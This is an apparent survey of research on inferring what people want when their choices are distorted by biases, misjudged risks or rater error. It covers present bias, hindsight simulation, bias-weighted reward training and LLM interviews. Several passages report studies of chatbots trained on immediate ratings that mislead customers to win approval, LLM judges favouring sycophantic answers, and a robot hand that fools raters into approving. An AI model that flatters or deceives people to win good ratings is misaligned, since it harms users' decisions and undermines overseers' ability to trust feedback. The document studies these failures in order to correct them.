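| What she prefers | How she chooses | Chance of these lunches | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Noisily rational | 5% | 5% |
| Doughnuts | Noisily rational | 14% | 15% |
| Café | Present-biased | 48% | 49% |
| Doughnuts | Present-biased | 30% | 31% |

It will be 80% confident that she is present-biased, but only 54% confident that she prefers the café.

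Evans and colleagues used a more detailed version, in which a fictional person walks around a small map of restaurants. Their system also accounts for whether people foresee their own temptation. Someone who doesn't may take the shortest road to the café and end up in the doughnut shop beside it, while someone who does may take a longer road to avoid the shop. When a walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, the system estimated a 59% chance that the walker preferred the café. A version that didn't model present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts.

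The system could also allow for false beliefs. If someone walks past a closed noodle shop and then eats at the café, they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by asking people to judge the same fictional walker's preferences. Of 50 people who saw the three meals, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hardly different from an even split. The test also shows only that the system's inferences somewhat resemble people's, since the walker had no real preferences to recover.

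As with the office workers' snack choices, the woman's lunches can't show which of her conflicting wishes is the real one. The present-bias model treats the wish she has at a distance as real, but this is an assumption.

Researchers have applied the same approach to other errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to when they plan. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models' choices, allowing for lapses, a tendency to repeat earlier ones and a failure to look more than one step ahead.

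### Options the person never noticed

Someone can also seem to have strange preferences because they overlooked a better option. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper, larger packet. A system that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

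The researchers simulated people choosing routes across 20-by-20 grids that contained patches of lava. Each simulated person chose the best route they knew of, and the system inferred that person's preferences using a wrong list of the routes they had considered. The researchers measured the harm from the wrong list by how much worse the system did than it would have with the right one.

The wrong list typically made no difference to how well the system did. When it did matter, the effects could cancel out. If the person had considered the best route, the average harm from leaving out some of the other routes equalled the average benefit from adding extra ones.

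The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best route and the system also left out routes that the person had rejected. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the system included every route the person had considered. Suppose the shopper had also rejected a third packet that was even smaller and more expensive. If the system includes that packet among her options, it has some evidence that she dislikes high prices, but if it leaves the packet out, it treats her choice as the worst available and may infer the opposite of what she wants. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should err towards assuming that people considered too many options rather than too few.

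### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Designers could also model the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A system designed to assume present bias might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

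"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) describes an attempt to avoid assuming particular biases by training a neural network to learn how people plan. The method still required assumptions, because behaviour alone can't determine both what a person wants and how they plan. One assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. The method also needed either some tasks in which the person's goal was known, or an assumption that people are close to rational.

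The researchers tested the network on twelve kinds of simulated people, including present-biased and overconfident ones, who walked around 14-by-14 grids in search of rewards. For each kind of person, the system saw 8,000 examples of behaviour. It then inferred what the person wanted and planned a route accordingly. The scores show how much of the possible reward those routes earned:

| How the system modelled people | Average score |
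|---|---|
| Assumed that they were perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assumed that they were noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned how they plan from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned how they plan, starting from rationality | 86% |
| Learned how they plan, with no starting point | 3% |

In the last row, the system had no information about whether people were seeking rewards or avoiding them, so its routes collected almost no reward.

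Learning therefore worked better than a wrong assumption, but all these versions used a neural network that could only approximate planning, which lowered their scores. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a system that calculated plans exactly scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. That gap of about 11 points is slightly larger than the biggest gain from learning over assuming noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to combine known biases with learning from data, at least until networks became better at planning.

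### When the wrong model is worse than none

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) removed the problem of poor planning by using small artificial worlds in which the system could calculate every probability exactly. They simulated people with eight kinds of error, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They found that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original guess.

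The lunch example shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman prefers the café, but the system observes her only on five days when she passes the doughnut shop, and she goes in every time. Under the noisy-rationality model, each visit multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by about 2.7, so five visits raise them from even to 148 to 1. A system that had never observed her would still assign equal odds to both preferences, which is closer to the truth.

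The present-bias model predicts that she will go into the shop most days whatever she prefers, so these lunches provide little evidence of her preference. After five doughnuts, the model assigns only a 65% probability that she prefers them.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one if the system models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far enough ahead merged safely between two cars, however much they cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, but one who cared less merged. The system considered four possible reward functions. After watching the far-sighted driver, it typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than a guess, compared with about 50% after watching the most short-sighted driver.

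In the small artificial worlds, seven of the eight errors revealed more about what people wanted than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the error. At other strengths, the same errors often made it harder to infer what people wanted. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might act short-sightedly on purpose when showing a robot what they want. That might help in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real road, since the short-sighted driver revealed a preference for speed by driving off the road.

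A system needs a precise model of irrational behaviour to benefit from it. But a rough model can still do better than one that assumes people are noisily rational. In many tests, the model only had to get the kind of error right, not its strength. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better.

### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small mistake about how people behave can lead to a large mistake about what they want. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial, they constructed a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the system expects but wants something very different from what it infers.

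This person differs from the system's model only at the exact dial settings that the system happened to record. A real person is unlikely to be unusual in just those places. The researchers therefore looked for conditions that would rule out such cases, and found one that gives this guarantee:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's predictions and the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the person's choices distinguish one reward from another. Halving the model's error also halves the guarantee's upper bound on the average squared error.

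The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding can't make a person first less likely and then more likely to choose an action. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can break this condition, although it held well enough in their experiments.

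The researchers also tested the idea on ten real people, who played a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from their flying, and the researchers could check its answer because they had chosen the position.

A system that assumed players flew almost perfectly gave poor estimates of the landing pad's location. Its estimates improved as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, and they saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a disastrous estimate. But they built the accurate model by copying the players' flights. The test therefore shows that a better model would help, but not how to build one when nobody knows what people are aiming for.

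Chan and colleagues' warning about wrong models is compatible with this guarantee because it concerns larger mistakes. In the lunch example, noisy rationality is the same as a present-bias model that multiplies later benefits by 1. Suppose the correct number is 0.7, and the system sees the original three lunches:

| Number the system assumes | Confidence that she prefers the café |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61% |
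| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1 (noisy rationality) | 27% |

An error of 0.1 in the assumption changes the system's confidence only slightly, but an error of 0.3 leads it to the opposite conclusion, with more confidence than it had in the right one. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows larger errors about what people want as the model of their behaviour gets worse.

The guarantee also covers errors in predicted behaviour, which may be much larger than the mistake that caused them. When people misjudge the odds, the limit on these errors contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight a person gives each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.98, as in the researchers' grid experiments, that factor is 2,500, so the guarantee may be very weak even if the system is only slightly wrong about what people believe. This fits Skalse and Abate's finding that inference can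 fail when a system is wrong about what people expect to happen. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data pointed to a single true reward function, which rules out some ambiguity in advance.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

All these methods need a model of how each error changes behaviour, which is difficult to write for the people who rate chatbots. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate the chance, D, that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then give that choice a weight:

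weight = logistic(k × (threshold − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D)))

The weight replaces b in the standard choice formula for that one comparison. The threshold is the value of D at which the weight is 0.5, and k determines how quickly the weight falls around it. On their larger dataset, the researchers used k = 30 and a threshold of 0.4:

| Estimated chance of bias, D | Weight |
|---|---|
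| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

So the formula almost ignores a choice when D is much above the threshold.

Changing b only for suspect choices can overturn a mistaken majority, which a change for everyone can't do. Suppose three raters choose the tempting answer to the Linda problem and one chooses the correct answer. If D is 0.5 for each mistaken choice and 0.3 for the correct one, the three mistaken choices together weigh 0.14 and the correct one weighs 0.95, so the reward model will learn to score the correct answer higher.

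Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. One had 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and neglect of base rates, and the other had about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. They reduced each question to one correct answer and one biased answer, and labelled the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

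Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the larger dataset's test questions correctly. Training changed its accuracy as follows:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with a fixed weight of 1 | Accuracy with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, ordinary training made the model choose the biased answer almost every time. Adjusting the weights made it more accurate than before training. Results were similar on the smaller dataset, where accuracy was 49.2% with adjusted weights and about 10% with ordinary training, but the 21 test questions were too few to show a clear improvement over the untrained model. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

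The detector's use of the rater's answer, as well as the question, also mattered. When the weights depended only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, accuracy was no better than with ordinary training. That version also gave less weight to raters who had not shown the bias.

These are large improvements, but the researchers generated the labels themselves, including the mistaken ones, in fixed proportions. Real raters' mistakes would vary from person to person and might be harder to recognise.

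The detector also needed some correct answers, because on the larger dataset it sometimes confused the biased answer with the correct one for a whole type of bias. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find these cases and reverse the detector's scores for those types. It then identified the more biased answer 82% of the time. For the 21 biases on which the detector was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the language model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

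Every question had one correct answer and one biased answer, so a detector that could spot the biased answer had practically solved the question. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights. A comparison with training on the detector's own choices would be more informative, because it would show whether the human ratings added anything.

The method also can't supply a missing answer. If all four raters choose the tempting answer to the Linda problem, reducing their weights doesn't create a vote for the correct one, and the reward model will still favour the wrong one. This may be why accuracy fell from 83% to 54% as correct labels became rarer. Outside a multiple-choice test, both answers may be wrong. If a user's café plan leaves out the rent and two chatbot answers both praise it, discounting the rater's choice between them won't give the reward model any information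 about the missing rent.

A language model used to detect raters' biases may share them. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges often preferred sycophantic answers, so they might not flag a rater's preference for flattery as a bias.

### Testing the methods on misjudged threats

The tests closest to misjudged threats used simulated people. Shah and colleagues included overconfident walkers, who underestimated their chance of slipping onto a square with a penalty. When these walkers also made random errors, the two systems that learned how the walkers planned scored 79% and 86%, compared with 84% for a system that assumed noisy rationality. Learning how people plan therefore gave little or no advantage for this kind of mistake.

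Hong and colleagues simulated people who crossed a grid with lava and underestimated a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The more these simulated people underestimated the danger, the less accurately the system inferred what they wanted. Across all these experiments, goals were inferred from the choices of only ten real people, who played a spacecraft game for the same researchers. The players misjudged gravity, but a crash in the game hurt nobody.

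None of these experiments tried to recover what real people wanted from choices distorted by fear. Chan and colleagues explain that this is difficult because researchers would need to know what people really want to check the system's answer, and they might be wrong about that too. Giving people a goal, as in the spacecraft game, avoids this problem but also removes most of the reasons for dread. Researchers could partly test the approach by paying people to take gambles whose odds they tend to misjudge, then seeing whether a system could work out the payments from their choices.

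Even a method that passed this test would struggle with the nervous flyer who pays $500 to take the train. A false belief about the risk and an unusually high value on her life explain her payment equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the designers assumed beforehand that the false belief was 99 times as likely, the system would keep those odds after watching her, and would tell her the true risk.

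That would probably be good advice, but the system's confidence would come entirely from its designers' view of what people are usually like.

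## Correcting for error by asking differently

All the methods for modelling bias start from choices people have already made and try to work out what went wrong. A developer can also try to get better answers in the first place through *preference elicitation*, which means choosing questions or choice situations to learn what someone wants. If the nervous flyer answers honestly, one question about the risk of a crash could reveal more than years of watching her take trains.

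But people often construct preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, so an answer that looks better may be one the questioner helped create.

### Asking after the outcome

Sometimes a developer can correct for people's errors just by asking for their ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated customer who wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. One chatbot recommended a set for $1,010, although its listing gave no resolution. Another correctly recommended one for $1,438. A customer who rates the conversation before the television arrives may well prefer the first chatbot.

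The researchers use two quantities to explain the problem. *Foresight value* is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what they believe after the conversation. *Hindsight value* is how well things turn out on average according to a separate model of the world that isn't given the chatbot's claims. False promises can raise foresight value, but a chatbot can raise hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

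Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, therefore uses a language model to simulate what the user does after the conversation and what happens next. The rater sees this simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations.

They tried it on chatbots that helped simulated customers choose among three products, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot could see every option's features, but customers had to ask. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. This is the "true utility" in the results for one shopping chatbot:

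| When the simulated rater judged the conversation | Average satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after it | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. True utility ended at −0.71, meaning at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern, and hindsight feedback improved true utility there too.

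Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each do one shopping task with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and could keep or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
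| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they gave no hint that one chatbot was misleading people.

### What a simulated outcome can miss

The training used no human ratings. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge. To check its judgments, the researchers showed ten of the scenarios to 30 people each. In all ten, the majority chose the same store as the model. That is encouraging, but a judge that disagreed with most people in one scenario out of four would still match the majority in all ten about 6% of the time. These scenarios also had a stated requirement and a clear right answer, unlike a quarrel between sisters.

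The simulated world can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting the facts. Their results support this. When the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But their argument addresses deception, not misjudgements the simulator shares with people. If the simulator has learned from people who exaggerate the danger of flying, it will simulate too many crashes, and training will favour chatbots that warn people off planes.

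A rater may also see too little of the outcome. In one failure the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper one, so the simulated outcome looked fine.

Slow harms are easy to miss for a similar reason. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps into the future, the rest can change the comparison between two pieces of advice by at most:

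γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ, the weight of each step relative to the one before, is 0.9 and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10 units. The unseen future can change the comparison by up to 3.1 units after ten steps, but by less than 0.05 after fifty. A comparison based on ten steps could therefore still miss a serious harm.

Comparing simulated futures may work worst for rare dangers. Suppose a $20 smoke alarm prevents one death in every 10,000 homes. If a life is worth $5 million, the alarm is worth $500. But a rater who sees one simulated future with the alarm and one without will usually see no fire in either, and will prefer the one that saved $20. The advice to skip the alarm would win about 9,999 comparisons in 10,000. Collecting more ratings would not help, because each comparison records which future was better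 but not by how much.

The shopping tasks avoid this problem because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A developer could show raters a summary of thousands of futures instead of a single future, but they would then have to weigh a tiny probability, which people do badly.

The shopping study also assigned participants their requirement, so the outcome could not change what they wanted, as it can in real life. The Texas voters whose candidate lost soon thought more highly of the winner, and someone who took a dull job on a chatbot's advice may rate the advice highly because she has got used to the job. By then she knows more about the job, but her rating partly reflects a preference that the advice created.

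### Asking about beliefs and values separately

A developer who can't wait for outcomes can break the question of what someone wants into separate questions about likelihood and harm. Suppose a woman has $300 to spend on either a burglar alarm or a set of smoke alarms, each of which would halve the risk it covers. She says she wants the burglar alarm. An assistant could simply record that answer, or it could ask how likely she thinks each event is in a given year and how bad it would be for her in dollars.

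| | Her estimate of the chance | How bad it would be for her | Expected yearly loss by her estimate | True chance (invented) | Expected yearly loss by the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $50 |
| Serious fire | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 | 0.3% | $1,500 |

By her own estimates of the probabilities, the burglar alarm is worth $500 a year and the smoke alarms $250. With the true probabilities, the burglar alarm is worth $25 and the smoke alarms $750. The assistant has changed only the probabilities and kept her view of how bad each event would be.

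Suppose her neighbour believes the same false figures and also wants a burglar alarm, but finds the thought of an intruder so horrible that a burglary would be as bad as losing $200,000. Even at the true chance of 1%, his expected loss from burglary is $2,000 a year, so he should still buy the alarm. Of the two, only she would want to change her mind after learning the true figures.

This works only if people can answer the questions. Someone who would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a 99% chance may not have a usable probability in mind. The money figures are also unreliable, since people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The table also has no column for the fear of living with a risk, and the woman might pay to be rid of that fear even if no burglar ever came. An assistant can partly check for this by giving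 her the true chances and letting her choose again. If she still wants the burglar alarm, either her four answers left something out or she doesn't believe the new figures.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a system could separate beliefs from goals without asking about either. Their system shows people pairs of short paths through a task and assumes that they score each path like this:

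score = rewards along the path + what the person expects to gain afterwards

The second part depends on the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and return through the opposite one, so every corner seemed close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the system recovered the same goal from both.

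It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons from each simulated person to do this accurately, far too many to ask of a real person. Learning was faster when both paths ended on the same square, because the person then expects the same future after either path and the choice depends only on the paths themselves.

An assistant could ask the nervous flyer to imagine a train journey and a flight that both ended with her safely in her hotel, then ask how much she would have paid to take the train instead. If she says $499.50, she dislikes the flight itself. If she says $0, she was probably paying to avoid a crash.

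People can also be wrong about what an AI system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that stops in front of a ball. A rater thinks the hand has grasped the ball and approves. The paper proposes counting the approval in favour of grasping, because that is what the rater believed had happened. It concedes that nobody can model such beliefs precisely, though a developer could at least ask raters what they think they saw.

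The assistant's decision is still open to dispute after the two parts are separated. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a person and an AI with the same tastes may still decide differently if their beliefs differ. If the assistant quietly orders smoke alarms, the woman will think it ignored her request. Telling her the figures gives her a chance to object, and may be enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed the kind of education they preferred. The paper itself requires only that a system not make such errors worse over time.

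An AI interviewer could still steer the result by supplying some facts and leaving out others. If it gave the woman the true figure for fires but not for burglaries, she would have a distorted picture even though everything it told her was accurate.

### Choosing which question to ask

Few people want to answer four questions before every purchase, so a system has to decide which questions are worth asking. The *expected value of information* is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if the system asks a question first.

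Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that the nervous flyer overestimates the risk and that she knows the risk but dreads flying. The train costs $300 more than the plane. If she overestimates the risk, explaining the accident statistics will lead her to fly and save $300. If she dreads flying, talk of crashes will upset her as much as losing $100, and she will take the train anyway. The assistant can work out whether to ask about her beliefs first:

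1. If it explains the statistics without asking, the average result is 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100, a gain of $100. Saying nothing gains $0, so explaining is the better choice.
2. If it asks and always gets the right answer, it explains only when she is mistaken. The average gain is 0.5 × $300, or $150.
3. The question is therefore worth $50, and the assistant should ask if answering costs her less than that in time and annoyance.

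The question is worth much less when the answer is less reliable. If the answer points to the right explanation 80% of the time, the question is worth only $10. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because even an answer that suggests dread leaves a 30% chance that she is mistaken. Explaining the statistics would then still gain $20 on average, so the assistant would explain them whatever she said.

In *active preference learning*, a system picks its own questions. Many methods choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty. This is easier to calculate because it doesn't require assigning a value to every outcome, but it can favour useless questions. The question whose answer is right 70% of the time reduces the assistant's uncertainty by about 12%, yet can't improve its decision.

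*BED-LLM* (2025) uses information gain to choose a language model's questions. In a test with 200 simulated users, this led to better film recommendations than simply prompting the model to ask questions, although another language model did the scoring. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one annotator judged which of two possible questions would reduce uncertainty more, and chose the one with the higher information gain in 153 of 200 cases. This doesn't show that the answers would have helped anyone. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) comes closer to the value of information, because its model weighs the number of questions a user has to answer against how well the result fits what they want.

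These calculations are limited to the explanations the designers thought of. If the woman avoids planes because of their effect on the climate, a question designed to distinguish between false beliefs and dread may never reveal that reason, though an open question might.

### Interviews by language models

Language models have made open questions practical because they can ask follow-up questions and interpret the replies. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples instead. GPT-4 then predicted how each of the 388 participants would answer new questions.

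The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. But the advantage over other methods was statistically clear only for articles and email addresses. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

The written paragraphs also showed why asking once may not be enough. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". This person had probably not thought of universities until an example came up. The example seems to have uncovered a preference, since nobody had argued for accepting such addresses.

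Later work trains models to ask users better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a complete user profile, generates questions that the profile answers, and removes those answers one by one. It then trains a model to reverse the process by asking for the missing information. This made the model better at moving from broad questions to specific ones and at finding out what users prefer.

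Asking people about their preferences can also make them less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two such questions. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about than in other parts. The questions may not be the only cause, because the recommendations that followed them also matched people's preferences better. Still, if an assistant asks a worried parent thoughtful questions and then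 gives a wrong figure for the risk, the parent might be less likely to notice the error than if the assistant had asked nothing.

### Could the interviewer steer the answer?

A system scored on how well it predicts people can also improve its score by making them more predictable. Li and colleagues looked for such influence by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had only written a paragraph. The two groups gave similar answers to the test questions, which is reassuring for short interviews in which nobody told the model to persuade anyone. But the comparison used the share of people who answered "yes" to each question, so it would miss opposite changes that cancelled out.

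The choice of questions could influence people even if each question is neutral. An interviewer that asks six questions about safety and none about cost might lead people to give safety too much weight, as students did with the weather when they compared California with the Midwest. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) treats each language model as having its own ranking of which information is worth seeking, so two models could draw the same person's attention to different things.

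People may not notice when an interviewer's leaning influences their answers. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer as impartial, but they saw only the questions it asked them. A more direct test would randomly assign people to interviewers with opposite leanings and ask everyone the same questions before the interview and a week later. If their answers moved towards their interviewer's leaning, the interview would have created part of the preference it recorded.

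### Reasons, balanced information and discussion

Some researchers want people to reconsider their answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose collecting people's values and linking them in a *moral graph*. Each link means that people consider one value wiser than another in a particular situation.

For example, a parent asks a chatbot whether to let a ten-year-old walk to school. One person thinks the answer should protect the child from strangers, and another thinks it should help the child learn to judge danger. If people who consider both find the second wiser, the graph gets a link from the first value to the second. A chatbot trained on the graph would give the second value more weight when parents ask similar questions.

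This requires more of people than picking the answer they like, and could expose a preference they would give up on reflection. But a link records only a judgment about values. If everyone involved greatly overestimates how often strangers kidnap children, they may agree that protection is wiser, and the graph would not reveal the mistake.

*Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in the late 1980s, supplies facts as well. Organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

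Fishkin and his colleagues described one such event in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five political issues. The share of Republicans who supported making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about four-fifths to two-fifths. A comparison group answered the same questions without attending, so news at the time can't easily explain the change.

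It is harder to know what the weekend changed. Participants learned facts and heard arguments, but they also spent days with strangers, and some may have dropped a view to be agreeable rather than to correct a mistake, such as a wrong figure. Organisers could compare people who only read the briefing with people who also joined the discussion, and ask both groups again months later.

A language model could run a similar process for one person at a time at much lower cost. But that person would have nobody else there to notice if the model left something out, whereas in a group, other participants may object when a moderator does so.

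### Training people to fit the model

Developers usually adjust a learning system's assumptions to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead taught people to answer in line with those assumptions.

They used a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one path takes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another takes three moves towards the goal and collects none, for a total of −3. A system built on the assumption that people add up each path's points, a rule called *partial return*, predicts that they will prefer the first path. But that path leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the second does, so the vehicle will finish with four points fewer. A system built on the assumption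 that people judge how far each path falls short of the best play, a rule called *regret*, predicts that they will prefer the second.

The researchers tried several ways of getting people to follow the rule that a system assumed:

| What they did | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules |
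| Taught people the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Taught the rule in one game and tested it in another | 10 | For partial return but not for regret |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly, and clearly only for partial return |

The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. Most of the changes helped a system learn what the game rewarded, but the system learned poorly from people who had been taught to use partial return. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule pushed people towards regret instead. Most groups had only nine or ten people, so the results are better evidence that wording can matter than they are a guide to which words to use.

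The difference between the two rules also matters for rare dangers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad idea. Similarly, a rater who sees that a house didn't burn down might still choose the advice to buy a smoke alarm if asked which advice reflects better decision-making. Nobody seems to have tried asking that question with simulated hindsight.

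Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people express what they want, not what they want. That is plausible in their game, because they taught every player what each object was worth and could check the answers. Chatbot raters have no list of what each answer is worth. If a developer trains them to choose honest answers over comforting ones, their ratings will partly measure how well they learned to do so. That may be a good thing to teach, but the objective then comes from the developer as well as the raters. The training also can't help raters who don't notice that the café plan leaves out rent.

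## Who decides what counts as a mistake

Suppose a town of 40,000 people uses an AI system to plan how it spends $1 million a year on safety. Most residents want the money to go first to a chemical depot, where a leak could kill 20 people. Spending it there would halve the yearly chance of a leak, which is about one in a thousand, and save one life a century on average. Spending the same money on dangerous road junctions would save one life a year. The system shows residents these figures, and 70% of them still want the depot first.

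The residents have now had the facts and chosen again, but the result is hard to interpret. Some residents don't believe the figures, because the depot's owner supplied them. Others accept the figures but lie awake worrying about a leak. Others say drivers choose their risk, while the depot's owner imposes one on everybody nearby. Only the first group is clearly disagreeing about a fact. Somebody has to decide whether the system should follow all of these people, correct some of them or override the vote.

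### Doing what residents ask

The simplest policy is to fund the depot. The residents pay for the work and live with the danger, and they may know things missing from the figures, such as how often the depot skips an inspection. Deferring to them also protects them from a system that treats disagreement as error. If the system assumes that anyone who understood the figures would choose the junctions, each resident who still chooses the depot counts as further evidence that residents are irrational, and no objection could show that the system was wrong.

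Economists have argued over a similar town. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) imagined 1,000 adults who would each pay $1,000 a year to remove a natural substance from their drinking water because they think it causes cancer. The ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for a campaign group, find no sign that it does. The residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Portney asked readers whether removing the substance was worth $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between. He then asked whether a company that had put the substance in the water should have to pay $1 million in damages.

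Someone might let the residents spend their own money on a groundless fear but refuse to make a company pay for it. The town with the depot is somewhere between these cases, because the 30% who prefer the junctions pay too.

Salanié and Treich (2009) argue in *Regulation in Happyville* that even an official who goes entirely by his own beliefs may have reason to pay for the clean-up, because citizens' fears can affect what they do. Suppose parents near the depot drive their children to school by a long detour around it. If the extra driving kills more than one person a year and the clean-up would end it, the clean-up would save more lives than work on the junctions.

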